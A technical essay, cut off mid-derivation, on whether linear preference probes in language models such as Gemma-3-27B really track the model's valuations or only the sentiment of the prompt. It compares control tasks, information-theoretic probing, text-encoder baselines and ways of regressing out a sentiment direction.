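# Limits of linear erasure and probe control tasks for ruling out sentiment as a confound

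## What a preference probe measures and why sentiment might explain it

A preference probe is a simple statistical model that predicts a language model's choices from the language model's internal activations. When chat models must complete one of two tasks, they pick some kinds far more often than others, and the ranking comes out much the same when researchers repeat the experiment. Whether anything inside the model corresponds to that ranking, such as an estimate of how good each option is, matters for understanding how models decide. For some philosophers, it also bears on whether a model could have welfare. The standing worry is that preference probes only detect sentiment. Preferred tasks often sound pleasant, so a probe that had only learned to tell cheerful text from grim text would predict many choices without detecting how much the model values each option.

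### Activations, probes and utilities

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it holds a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. The residual stream is the running vector that passes from one layer to the next, with each layer adding its output. In Gemma-3-27B, an openly available chat model from Google, this vector has 5,376 entries.

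A linear probe gives each entry a weight, sums the products and adds a constant:

predicted score = w · x + b

Here x is the activation, w the list of weights and b the constant. Researchers fit w and b by regression on examples whose correct scores they already know. This doesn't change the language model's own weights, and the model's later layers may not use the information the probe picks up.

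For a preference probe the right scores have to come from choices, and choices are not numbers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, supplied a conversion that later probe studies took over. They put together 500 short outcomes ("You receive a pet parrot" is one), showed them in pairs to 23 models, and asked each model to name the one it preferred with a single letter. They swapped the order of the options as well, so that a habit of answering "A" would not pass for a preference. Then they treated the utility of an outcome x as a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), which gives the probability of choosing x over y as

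P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. Statisticians call this a Thurstonian model. When the square root equals 1, a gap of zero between the means gives a 50% chance of choosing x, a gap of one gives 84%, and a gap of two gives 98%. Fitting the model means finding the means and variances that best reproduce the choices.

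The scores are useful only if the model's choices are coherent, and in large models they largely are. Mazeika and colleagues sampled sets of three outcomes and checked for cycles (x over y, y over z, yet z over x). In the largest models, the probability of a cycle fell below 1%. They also trained linear probes on the activations for single outcomes. As model size increased, the probes' accuracy in predicting choices approached that of the directly fitted utilities.

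Unlike sentiment, which has a neutral point, these scores are only comparative, so adding 10 to every mean leaves every predicted choice the same. A high utility therefore shows that a task outranks others, but does not establish whether the model represents it as good. Even if every task on a list were repellent, one would still rank highest.

### One probe in detail

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 6,000 tasks that a chat model might realistically receive. The tasks came from five public collections: real user requests (WildChat), short instructions (Alpaca), competition mathematics (MATH), harmful requests (BailBench), and prompts that set one value against another (STRESS-TEST). Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, a larger open model from Alibaba, were given two tasks at a time and chose which to complete.

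The probe instead reads the activation for each task on its own, at the end-of-turn token, which closes the user's message. At that point the model has processed the whole task but has not started its answer. On Qwen, the team used the last token before the reply, which worked slightly better.

Ordinary regression on Gemma would have 5,376 weights to fit and only 4,000 training tasks, so it could match every training utility exactly without learning anything useful. Gilg and colleagues therefore used ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the squared size of the weights. They chose the penalty strength using 1,000 further tasks and tested the result on another 1,000, whose utilities came from a separate round of choices. They call the fitted weight vector w the preference vector.

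On the held-out tasks, the probe's scores correlated with the utilities at r ≈ 0.87 for Gemma and r ≈ 0.94 for Qwen. To check whether the probe had only learned which topics the model likes, the team sorted the tasks into 14 topics, trained the probe on 13 and used it to predict utilities on the one left out, repeating this for each topic. The correlations fell only to about 0.83 for Gemma and 0.87 for Qwen. The team also trained a baseline probe on the output of a separate text encoder, a model that turns a text into a vector summarising its content. Both preference probes predicted the utilities better than the baseline did, by a wider margin on unseen topics.

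Prediction alone does not show that the model uses the direction, so the team also tried steering, which adds a direction to the activations while the model runs. At layer 23 of Gemma, they added the preference vector to the tokens of one task in a pair and subtracted it from the tokens of the other. Across 150 pairs, the probability of choosing the task with the added vector went from about 0.01 at the most negative strength to about 0.99 at the most positive. A random direction of the same size had no effect. The preference vector's effect was much larger than the shift of roughly 17 percentage points on borderline pairs in an earlier write-up of the project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*. The team chose the displayed range of strengths after looking at the results, so the exact endpoints are exploratory. The same procedure barely worked on Qwen, where the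 largest swing in a pilot of ten pairs was 0.06, even though the Qwen probe is more accurate than the Gemma probe.

### Tone, described emotion, valence and preference

Several properties of a task prompt tend to vary together, and the dispute over sentiment depends on distinguishing them. Sentiment is the positive or negative tone of the words. Described emotion is what someone in the text feels. Valence is how good or bad the model represents something as being, regardless of tone. The model's choices show its preferences. Affect is the general term for the emotional properties, including valence, particular emotions, and arousal (how intense or activated a state is).

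Suppose a user asks for a short story about a widower who clears out his wife's wardrobe in the week after her funeral. The tone is bleak and the emotion is grief. But fiction is among the kinds of task Gemma most favours, according to the project's earlier write-up, so the model may well choose this request over a cheerful one for tips on keeping a tidy desk. If it represents the funeral as bad and the writing task as good, then even valence has two values in this prompt. A sentiment probe should score the prompt low and a preference probe should score it high.

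The real data also include the opposite case, in which disliked tasks contain some promotional vocabulary. Among the three tasks that Gemma's default persona liked least in Gilg and colleagues' list, one is about using deepfake videos of "satisfied customers" for promotion, and another asks which supplements one can falsely claim "reverse aging".

In *Do bots feel bad?*, Williams (2026) defines valence in the strict sense as how pleasant or unpleasant a state is for whoever is in it. Williams holds that a system could have preferences or make value judgements without any such state. A cool-headed chess player, for example, can follow the changing value of a position without much pleasure or displeasure. Williams regards the steering result on Gemma as the strongest evidence so far for a common scale of value that drives a model's choices, but as only a weak marker of valence in this strict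 sense. The sentiment objection also calls the scale of value into question.

### The sentiment objection

In the task list from Gilg and colleagues, the three best-liked tasks ask for an "engaging" and "constructive" introduction, a "creative and intuitive" analogy, and a "comedic" story. The three least-liked involve bribes, false claims and deepfakes. Tone accounts for a fair part of the difference between the two ends of the scale, though other features may differ too. A regression will use any feature that lowers its error, so a preference probe could be relying on sentiment. Ridge regression makes this more likely because its penalty shrinks weights most along directions in which the activations vary little. This favors a strong tone signal over a faint value signal.

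The headline results do not rule out sentiment as the explanation. A probe that predicts preferences well on unseen topics has not just memorised topics, but it could still be detecting tone, since requests in coding, cookery and law can all be pleasant or unpleasant. The steering results do not settle the question either without a comparison to steering with tone itself, which might have the same effect.

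In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) built a positive-minus-negative direction from short first-person passages about states such as serenity and dread. They added it while a model wrote about one of two meaningless "zones", then removed it and asked the model which zone it would continue in. Positive steering made the passages more positive in tone and the model more likely to choose that zone. When the model read the same text afresh without steering, the text alone still affected its choice. Tone can therefore cause preferences as well as accompany them. This complicates calling sentiment a "confound", which normally means a third variable that produces an association between two others. If a model picks a task partly because it sounds nice, the task's tone is one of the reasons for the choice.

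Berg and Kaiser also found an effect when the visible text was held fixed and only the stored traces of earlier steering could carry it. The effect was robust in five of their seven models, but not in Gemma-3-27B. On that model, their direction built from emotional passages had no reliable effect on choice through those traces, while Gilg and colleagues' preference vector shifted choice almost completely. The designs are too different to show whether the two directions differ in kind, since Berg and Kaiser switched their steering off before the choice and Gilg and colleagues left theirs on.

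If the probe's score depended only on sentiment, it could not correlate with utility more strongly than sentiment does. A correlation of 0.87 means that sentiment would have to account for about 75% of the variance in Gemma's utilities, and for Qwen the figure is about 89%. That is a lot for tone to explain, given that Gemma strongly prefers mathematics and a problem about colliding steel balls has hardly any tone. The text encoder's results also count against the sentiment explanation, because an encoder of that size presumably represents the tone of a request well, and it still predicted utilities less accurately.

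Gilg and colleagues also refitted the probe five times, leaving out one collection of tasks each time. Leaving out the harmful requests changed the preference vector's direction the least. The cosine between the old and new directions was 0.96, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.71 when the everyday Alpaca instructions were left out. If the contrast between nasty and nice requests had shaped the vector, removing the harmful ones should have changed its direction a lot. The comparison makes the probe look somewhat better than it should, because the harmful requests made up a tenth of the training tasks and Alpaca a quarter.

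So the simplest version of the objection, that the probe detects only the tone of the words, is already somewhat doubtful. In a subtler version, the model may have an internal positive–negative signal that goes beyond wording and responds to solvable problems as well as to cheerful adjectives, and the probe may be detecting that signal.

### Emotion vectors and a shared axis

Two lines of work have looked for such a signal directly. Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), at the AI company Anthropic, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*. As Williams describes the method, they collected stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over its stories and subtracted the average for all the other emotions to get an "emotion vector". The main axis of variation among these vectors correlated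 at r = 0.81 with human ratings of how positive or negative the emotions are. The vectors also predict the model's preferences, and Berg and Kaiser cite the work as showing that the vectors causally influence those preferences.

That result seems to support the sentiment objection. However, Sofroniew and colleagues found that the same emotion vectors respond whether the emotion belongs to the user, the assistant or a character in a story. A correlation between these vectors and preference might therefore reflect only the emotion that the text describes, not how the model evaluates the task.

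The model's preferences may be related more to an emotion's arousal than to its valence, meaning whether it is positive or negative. Anthropic ran a similar analysis on a later model for the system card (the technical document that accompanies a release) of Claude Mythos Preview. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, reports that on preferred tasks, emotion-probe activations correlated with arousal at +0.35 to +0.43 across models, and with valence at −0.14 to +0.22. Anthropic concluded in the system card that the probes track heightened engagement rather than positive affect. On these figures, "the model likes what sounds happy" is a poor summary of its preferences. The figures also suggest that removing a single positive–negative direction would not fully control for affect, because arousal would remain.

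Lu, Song and Wang (2025) reached a more radical conclusion in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*. They asked Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct whether it supported or opposed 175 value statements, such as "Abortion should be a legal option." They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, to the activations at the last token before the answer. At layer 28 of 48, the first component explained 26.3% of the variance and correlated with the model's decision at r = 0.892. No other component's correlation exceeded 0.3.

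Then they compared this axis with others built from different material. When the model classified words as positive or negative, the words' positions on the judgement axis correlated with their positions on a separately derived valence axis at r = 0.964. When it judged claims such as "a" coming before "b" in the alphabet, the correlation with a truth axis was r = 0.995. Steering along the judgement axis changed how the model classified the sentiment of news headlines. It also shifted choices between words of opposite valence, but had no significant effect on pairs like "apple" and "banana". Steering shifted both value judgements and sentiment judgements in all eight models they tried. Lu and colleagues named the direction the Valence-Assent Axis because it appears to combine "good" and "true".

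The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because they compare where items fall along two axes, and the items form two clusters, true and false or positive and negative. Scores along any two axes that separate the clusters will correlate highly, even if the axes point in noticeably different directions. The activations also come from just before the model gives a judgement, so the shared component may be closer to "about to say yes" than to a lasting representation of value. Lu and colleagues expect the axis to matter little when a prompt calls for no stance. Gilg's probe reads a plain task prompt that asks for no judgement, and whether the axis plays a role there is an open question. Still, Lu and colleagues' result raises the possibility, usually left out of the sentiment objection, that sentiment and value are not separate inside the model.

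### Three hypotheses and two tests

The sentiment-only hypothesis is that the probe measures sentiment, which happens to correlate with utilities. The correlated-value hypothesis is that the probe measures a separate representation of value that tends to rise and fall with sentiment. The shared-representation hypothesis is that the model uses the same direction for both sentiment and value, roughly as Lu and colleagues propose.

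The most common way to decide between the sentiment-only and correlated-value hypotheses is to remove sentiment from the activations and test whether a probe can still predict utilities. Sentiment can be removed by projecting out a single direction or with a method such as LEACE, which makes sentiment linearly unpredictable while changing the activations as little as possible. If the removal is perfect, the correlation between the probe's predictions and the utilities should drop to about zero under the sentiment-only hypothesis, but only shrink under the correlated-value hypothesis. The size of the drop depends on the correlation ρ between sentiment and utility. Even a probe that predicted utility perfectly before the removal would fall to a correlation of √(1 − ρ²), which is 0.87 when ρ is 0.5 and 0.6 when ρ is 0.8.

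Under the shared-representation hypothesis, the correlation should also drop to about zero, even though the probe was measuring value. A correlation that survives erasure is therefore evidence against both the sentiment-only hypothesis and a strict version of the shared-representation hypothesis, but a drop to about zero would not distinguish between them.

Text that carries value but no emotional tone makes a better test. Gilg and colleagues tested their probe on commonsense factual claims, half of them true and half false, and its average scores for the two groups differed by about 1.9 standard deviations on Gemma and 1.3 on Qwen. A probe that detected only tone would be unlikely to separate the groups. A probe that tracked a shared axis for "good" and "true" would separate them, and so would one that tracked a plain representation of value in a model that prefers to state truths. The finding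 therefore weakens the sentiment-only hypothesis but does not help decide between the other two.

In the other common test, the control task, researchers train the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels and measure how much better it does on the real ones, a difference called selectivity. This test addresses a more basic concern, that a regression with thousands of weights could extract nearly anything from an activation.

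## What probe control tasks can and cannot rule out

Researchers who probed language models for grammar faced this problem well before anyone probed for preferences. They trained small models, called probes, to predict parts of speech from activations and got accuracies above 95%. But they could not tell how much of that accuracy came from the language model's representations and how much from what the probe learned in training. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure the probe's contribution.

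### Random labels for words

Their main example was part-of-speech tagging. The probe took the activation for one word in a sentence and predicted one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. The activations came from ELMo, a language model from 2018, and the sentences came from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection with hand-labelled grammar.

Hewitt and Liang built the control task by assigning a random tag to each distinct word in the vocabulary. If "bank" was assigned the tag for past-tense verbs, every occurrence of "bank" had that tag in both the training and test sentences, regardless of its role in the sentence. They drew the tags with the same frequencies as in the real data, so that favouring common tags would help a probe about equally in both tasks. Then they trained the same kind of probe on the same activations to predict the random tags.

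Grammar is no help here. The probe can succeed only by identifying the word from its activation and storing that word's tag in its weights. Because each tag stays with its word, memorising pays off at test time for every word that also occurred in training, and for the rest the probe can only guess. Hewitt and Liang then defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

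A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the network has far more capacity to memorise, although the linear probe's 71.2% on the random tags is also substantial. When the task was to find which other word each word depends on grammatically, the network scored slightly higher on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

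Hewitt and Liang also looked for settings that would make the network more selective. Dropout, the usual remedy, switches off random units during training, but it did not reliably help. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points, while accuracy on the real tags stayed at 97.2%. Penalising large weights could also help, and ridge regression applies such a penalty in preference probes.

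Hewitt and Liang also used selectivity to compare layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). A likely explanation is that words are easier to identify from the first layer, and a probe can assign mostly correct tags from word identity alone. Control tasks are good at exposing this particular shortcut because Hewitt and Liang designed them around word identity.

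Researchers still use control tasks. Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, built one for part-of-speech data in six languages and ran it on seven models. Selectivity was positive at every layer in every language except Igbo. They also probed for the topic of news articles, where each label applies to a whole text. They describe control tasks as "not applicable to sentence-level tasks", so they compared their topic probes with probes on an untrained network instead.

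A utility also belongs to a whole prompt, so preference probes face the same difficulty. One substitute is to shuffle the real labels among the examples. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu et al., 2026) does this for a probe that predicts whether Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, will obey the system prompt or the user when the two conflict. The probe's accuracy was 0.97 with the real labels and between 0.494 and 0.498 with shuffled ones, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

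### Disputes over what selectivity measures

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the idea that memorising is a fault in a probe. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where T is the tag and R the activation. H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag beforehand, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the activation. No probe can remove more uncertainty than the activation allows, so every probe gives a lower estimate of the true quantity, and a more powerful probe gives a closer one. On this view, shrinking a probe to make it more selective just makes the estimate worse. Pimentel and colleagues call the choice between "the representation encodes the structure" and "the probe learned the task" a false dichotomy, since a probe can learn a task only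 from information that is there to learn from.

Pimentel and colleagues also raise a problem for probing in general. A model computes its activations from the text, and processing never adds information, so the activations cannot contain more information about the tags than the sentence does. The same holds for utilities, since anyone who knew enough about Gemma could work out from the prompt whatever its activations reveal about how it ranks a task. The interesting difference between activations and raw text must then be how easily the information can be extracted, and they acknowledge that the field needed a proper definition of that.

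Instead of random labels, they compare an activation with a stripped-down version of itself. A "control function" c keeps only part of the activation's content, such as the identity of the word, and the gain is what the full activation adds:

gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R))

They estimated this for BERT, a 2018 model from Google, in eleven languages. In six of them, BERT's activations yielded no more information about parts of speech than a control limited to the word itself. Most words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe can reach very high accuracy from vocabulary alone.

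*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) defines how easily a probe can extract tags from activations by the number of bits needed to transmit the tags. Suppose Alice has both the activations and the tags, Bob has only the activations, and Alice must send Bob the tags in as few bits as possible. A probe can shorten the message because a tag to which it assigns probability p takes −log₂ p bits to send. Alice first sends the tags for 0.1% of the data without a probe. She and Bob then train the same probe on those examples and use it to encode the tags up to 0.2%, retrain, continue to 0.4%, and so on until Bob has every tag. If a simple rule connects activations to tags, the probe learns it early and the remaining tags take very few bits, but if the probe has to memorise, its predictions stay poor for a long time and the total is large. Voita and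 Titov call this the online code. In their other method, the variational code, the total also includes the bits needed to describe the probe's weights.

They reran Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers and counted the bits. These are the results with the variational code:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
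|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 kilobits | 267 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 kilobits | 470 kilobits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 kilobits | 612 kilobits |

At layer 1, the probe's accuracies on real and random tags differ by less than six points, but the random tags take more than five times as many bits to encode. At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on random tags, so selectivity is negative, yet the real tags have a much shorter code. Code length also stayed stable when Voita and Titov changed the size of the probe, whereas selectivity varies with probe size.

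*Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) showed that a probe's accuracy on a control task also depends on the language model. Control tasks assume that because the labels are random and unrelated to the model, any success comes from the probe alone, which implies that the probe should do equally well on any activations. Li and colleagues trained probes on a control task using activations from GPT-2 and from a copy of GPT-2 with randomly reset weights. With the reset weights, the linear probe's accuracy fell from 48.8% to 35.8%, and a neural network probe's fell from 69.6% to 45.7%. A probe has to identify the word before it can assign the random tag, and a trained model's activations evidently make that easier.

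So a high control score may come from an informative activation as well as from an overly powerful probe. This affected the ranking when Li and colleagues compared three methods. Their own method, in which GPT-2 itself outputs the answer to the grammatical question after a learned prefix, had the lowest selectivity, although it also learned least from the copy with random weights. Selectivity therefore depends on the activations as well as on what the probe can do. Hewitt and Liang had partly anticipated this when they attributed the difference between ELMo's layers to word identity.

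### Why a sentiment probe would pass

None of these refinements addresses the sentiment objection. Suppose a prompt's tone can be decoded perfectly from Gemma's activations and correlates with utility at 0.6. A probe that decodes only tone will then score 0.6 on the real utilities and about zero on random ones. A probe that decodes a separate value signal, also correlated with utility at 0.6, will get the same two scores. Random labels are unrelated to both tone and value, so the comparison cannot show which one a probe decodes.

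Code length cannot rule out sentiment either. A short code means that a simple rule maps the activations to the labels, and "score pleasant text higher" is a very simple rule. If tone is easier to read from the activations than value, a sentiment probe could even have a shorter code than a value probe with the same accuracy. Someone who raises the sentiment objection can accept that the activations hold the information the probe uses and still dispute what that information is about.

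A researcher could design a control around tone, as Hewitt and Liang designed theirs around word identity. For instance, they could sort the prompts into ten bands from grim to cheerful, give each band a random utility, and train a probe on those utilities. A good score would show that a probe can exploit tone when the labels depend on it, but not that the probe trained on real utilities does so. Similarly, a score of 71.2% on random tags does not show that the linear probe got its real tags by memorising.

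### Random utilities for whole prompts

Control tasks also face a practical obstacle because prompts do not recur the way words do. Suppose we gave every task in Gilg and colleagues' collection a random utility, trained a probe on 4,000 tasks and tested it on 1,000 others. The test tasks' utilities would be unrelated to the training data, so the expected correlation would be zero whether the probe was ridge regression, an enormous neural network or a lookup table. With 1,000 test tasks, the measured correlation would vary around zero by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1/√1000, or 0.03.

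Selectivity for the Gemma probe would then be about 0.87 − 0 = 0.87, the same as its accuracy. In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, the control score distinguished between probes with the same accuracy because memorised words came up again in the test. Here the control score would be the same for every probe, so it would not measure capacity. The held-out test on real utilities has already ruled out success by memorising individual prompts.

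The shuffled control is therefore useful only for catching mistakes. If some prompts occur in both the training and the test set and keep their random utilities, the control correlation will rise above zero, and the repetition has probably inflated the real result too. A bug that scores the probe on its own training tasks would have the same effects, because a regression with thousands of weights can fit those tasks even when their utilities are random. Balp-Straffon and colleagues' result of just under 0.5 with shuffled labels makes a leak in the pipeline unlikely, but it has no bearing on whether their probe detects the conflict or something correlated with it.

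The obvious repair is to assign the random utilities to groups that do recur, and topics are the natural choice. Say that every coding task gets 1.3, every cookery task −0.4, and so on through 14 topics. The probe can now do well on unseen tasks, but it hardly needs to memorise anything. Suppose that for each topic k there is a linear readout wₖ · x that is close to 1 for tasks on that topic and close to 0 for all others. If uₖ is the random utility of topic k, then the weighted sum

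u₁(w₁ · x) + u₂(w₂ · x) + … + u₁₄(w₁₄ · x)

gives every task the right utility. This sum is itself a single linear probe, whose weights are u₁w₁ + … + u₁₄w₁₄. Any assignment of numbers to topics is therefore within reach of a linear probe, provided the topics are linearly readable, and in a large model they generally are.

A high score on this control would repeat Li and colleagues' finding, since it would reflect how well the activations represent topic. It could also make a good preference probe look bad, because the random utilities are constant within each topic, while the real ones vary from task to task and contain measurement noise. If the probe reached 0.95 on the random version and 0.87 on the real one, selectivity would be −0.08, but this would not mean the probe was worthless. If whole topics were left out of training, the control score would drop to about zero or below, because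 the training data would contain no information about the random utilities assigned to those topics.

Topic recognition is a real concern for preference probes. Gilg and colleagues fitted a probe on Gemma, removed its direction from the activations, and fitted a new probe to what was left, repeating this several times. The later probes predicted the utilities of new tasks nearly as well as the original when the topics were familiar, but their performance collapsed on unseen topics. The team concluded that the later probes relied on topic-specific confounds. Such confounds are evidently enough to produce a high correlation on familiar topics, so the original probe's correlation of 0.83 on unseen topics is more informative.

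### Predicting utilities from tone or metadata

Pimentel and colleagues' gain measure suggests a better comparison for the sentiment objection. The control should contain the suspected confound, sentiment, instead of arbitrary labels. We can then measure how much information the activation adds beyond sentiment.

The most direct version predicts the utilities from tone alone. A researcher scores each prompt for sentiment, using human raters or an automatic classifier, fits a regression from that score to the utilities, and tests it on the same held-out tasks as the preference probe. The regression should allow a curve because the relation may not be linear. For example, mathematics tasks are neutral in tone but have high utilities for Gemma, which may well exceed those of some cheerful requests. A fair version would also include arousal and particular emotions, because a single positive–negative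 score is a weak baseline for a probe with thousands of weights.

If the preference probe clearly beats this baseline, it must be using information that the sentiment scores leave out. That counts against the sentiment-only hypothesis to the extent that the scores capture tone well. The extra information need not be value, since sentiment scores also leave out topic, difficulty and length. A probe that fails to beat the baseline may still use more than sentiment, because two predictors can be equally accurate and make different errors. Comparing a regression on both the probe's output and the sentiment scores with a regression on the scores alone would test whether the probe adds information.

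*I built a public arena where people attack a pro human*, a forum post, describes a direction for human values in the open model OLMo-3-32B that passed basic checks that it was not just sentiment, length or a preference for taking action. In six extra pairs where both options were equally assertive, the direction always ranked the kind option above the cruel one. But six pairs is a very small sample, and kindness and cruelty usually differ in tone as well as in value, so this result does little to rule out sentiment.

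A metadata baseline uses facts about how the researchers built the dataset. Balp-Straffon and colleagues make a good case for it. Their examples varied in which instructions conflicted, how the system and user instructions were each worded, and which side got which instruction. A classifier given only these labels, without activations, predicted whom Llama would obey with an accuracy of 0.80. They argue that their probe should therefore be compared with 0.80 rather than chance, which reduces its lead from 47 points to 17. On two other models, the probe's lead over the metadata baseline was 20 and 16 points.

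Even the 17 points may somewhat overstate how well the probe detects the conflict itself. The metadata classifier adds up a separate contribution from each label, so it would miss interactions between labels, such as a model obeying requests for JSON only when the user makes them. It also had no information about which of 50 underlying tasks the prompt contained. A probe could outperform the classifier by picking up such details without representing the conflict.

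For task preferences, the corresponding metadata would be the topic, the source collection and the length of the prompt. The simplest predictor gives every new task the average utility of its topic. A preference probe that beats it must be distinguishing tasks within topics, so it can't have learned only that mathematics is good and bribery is bad. But tone also varies within topics. Two equally hard coding requests can differ greatly in politeness, so a probe could beat the metadata baseline by a wide margin and still be tracking only sentiment. A strong metadata baseline is mostly useful for showing how much of a probe's correlation could be achieved without using the model's internals.

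### The text-encoder baseline

Gilg and colleagues' text-encoder probe is a more demanding baseline, because the encoder's vector can represent topic, wording and tone together without access to Gemma's processing.

The choice of encoder mattered a lot. The project's earlier write-up, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, used a small encoder with 22 million parameters. Its probe correlated with the utilities at 0.35 on unseen topics, against 0.82 for the probe on Gemma. A commenter objected that this was not a fair baseline and proposed Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which is over 300 times larger. The author agreed, tried it, and reported that it nearly matched the 0.63 scored by a probe on the pre-trained version of Gemma (before chat training), so a good part of the Gemma probe's original lead was due to the weak baseline.

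In the later paper, both preference probes beat the baseline, the larger encoder, on held-out tasks. They ordered a larger share of pairs correctly, and their predictions correlated more strongly with the utilities.

Gilg and colleagues concede that the encoder baseline "carries some evaluative structure", partly because they trained its probe on utilities, so the regression would pick up anything evaluative in the encoder's vector. The encoder was competitive with the preference vector at separating true statements from false ones, and better at separating harmful requests from benign ones at the end of the user's message. This makes the preference vector's success with true and false statements somewhat less impressive, since a linear probe can evidently separate them without access to the model whose preferences are being studied.

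Gemma's advantage over the encoder means that the utilities are easier to read off linearly from Gemma's activations than from the encoder's. By Pimentel and colleagues' argument, it cannot mean that Gemma's activations contain information that is missing from the prompt. A representation of Gemma's own valuations would explain the advantage. But Gemma is also more than three times the size of the encoder and may understand the tasks better, including how difficult or unpleasant they are.

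The encoder may also capture tone less well than its size suggests. Developers mostly train encoders for search and similar purposes, which reward placing texts on the same subject close together, so a complaint and a compliment about the same hotel may get similar vectors. If the encoder blurs tone and Gemma does not, a probe on Gemma that used only sentiment would still predict utilities better than the encoder. Training a sentiment probe on each set of vectors and comparing their accuracy would show whether this is the case. If the encoder predicts sentiment as well as Gemma does but still predicts utilities worse, then the wording's tone does not explain Gemma's lead.

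An untrained network, like the one Aduah and Meyer used, would be an easier baseline to beat. Li and colleagues' linear probe still assigned 38.8% of the real part-of-speech tags correctly on the copy of GPT-2 with random weights, compared with 12.6% for always choosing the most common tag. So even a network with random weights preserves much of the information about which words are present, and a preference probe that outperformed one trained on such a network would be detecting more than words like "bribe". But a language model also learns to recognise tone during training, so this comparison would do little to rule out sentiment.

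Comparing Gemma with its own pre-trained version controls for model size. Both versions have the same architecture and were pre-trained on the same text, so the pre-trained one should encode a prompt's gloominess about as well. Yet its correlation on unseen topics was 0.63, compared with 0.82 for the chat model. The differences were largest on safety-related topics, mathematics and coding, and in mathematics, at least, tone is an unlikely explanation. Comments on the write-up identified a flaw in the comparison. The chat model's activations came from a marker at the boundary between the user's turn and the model's, while the pre-trained model's came from the last token of the prompt. Chat training may have taught the model to summarise the whole prompt at that boundary, which would improve almost any probe there.

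The same reader suggested a crossover that would avoid this. It uses the activations of each of two models, A and B, to predict the choices of both. If A's activations predict A's choices better than B's activations do, and B's predict B's choices better than A's do, then the reason can't be that one model reads the text better, because that model's activations would predict both sets of choices better. Both models also see prompts with the same tone, although they might react to it differently. Gilg had difficulty finding a suitable pair, since most models have rather similar preferences.

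## How a sentiment direction is regressed out or erased

Baselines such as sentiment scores and text encoders estimate how well a probe could predict utilities from tone and wording. Researchers can also start from the preference probe, take the sentiment out, and check whether the probe still works. The terms "removing", "projecting out" and "controlling for" sentiment refer to at least four different calculations for doing this, which can give very different answers on the same data.

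### Four calculations with similar names

Let x be an activation, w the preference probe's weights, v a sentiment vector with as many entries as w, and z a sentiment score for each prompt, from human raters or a classifier. A researcher could then do any of the following:

- Orthogonalise the weights: subtract from w the part that points along v, which leaves w − (w·v / v·v) v, and score the prompts with the new weights.
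- Residualise the scores: compute the probe's score w·x for every prompt, regress the scores on z, and keep what the regression fails to predict.
- Residualise the activations: regress each coordinate of x on z, subtract the prediction, and apply the probe to what remains.
- Erase and refit: edit the activations so that no linear model can predict z from them, then train a new preference probe on the edited activations.

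A small example shows how far the results can differ. Suppose an activation has only two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, each with mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.6 between them. Sentiment equals x₁. The preference probe's score is x₁ + x₂, and for simplicity the utility equals this score. The score has variance 1 + 1 + 2(0.6) = 3.2 and covariance 1.6 with sentiment, so its correlation with sentiment is 1.6/√3.2, or 0.89.

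The sentiment vector is (1, 0) and the probe's weights are (1, 1). Orthogonalising the weights against the sentiment vector leaves (0, 1), so the new score is x₂. The new weights are at right angles to the sentiment vector, but x₂ still has a correlation of 0.6 with sentiment.

Regressing the old scores on sentiment gives a slope of 1.6, and the residual is

(x₁ + x₂) − 1.6x₁ = x₂ − 0.6x₁

The residual's covariance with x₁ is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so it is uncorrelated with sentiment. Its variance is 1 + 0.36 − 0.72 = 0.64, a fifth of the original 3.2.

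Residualising the activations gives the same result as residualising the probe's output, but takes more steps. The first coordinate becomes 0 and the second becomes x₂ − 0.6x₁, so the probe, which adds the two coordinates, outputs x₂ − 0.6x₁. The two methods always agree for a linear probe, because the regression slope of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the slopes.

The choice strongly affects the conclusion. The orthogonalised score x₂ correlates with utility at 0.89, so removing sentiment seems to have barely affected the probe. The residual x₂ − 0.6x₁ correlates with utility at only 0.45, which is the maximum possible here for any score uncorrelated with sentiment, since √(1 − 0.89²) is about 0.45.

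Refitting also changes what the test measures. Residualising the scores shows whether the original probe predicts utilities beyond what sentiment predicts. A refitted probe may use information that the original did not, for instance a third coordinate to which the original gave no weight. Its success would show that the activations contain more than sentiment, but the original probe's scores could still have mostly reflected tone. Comparing the old and new weight vectors would help to show whether the refitted probe relies on information that the original did not use.

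### When a right angle is enough

Orthogonalising failed in the example because of the choice of sentiment vector. For any linear score, the covariance with sentiment is

Cov(w·x, z) = w · Sxz

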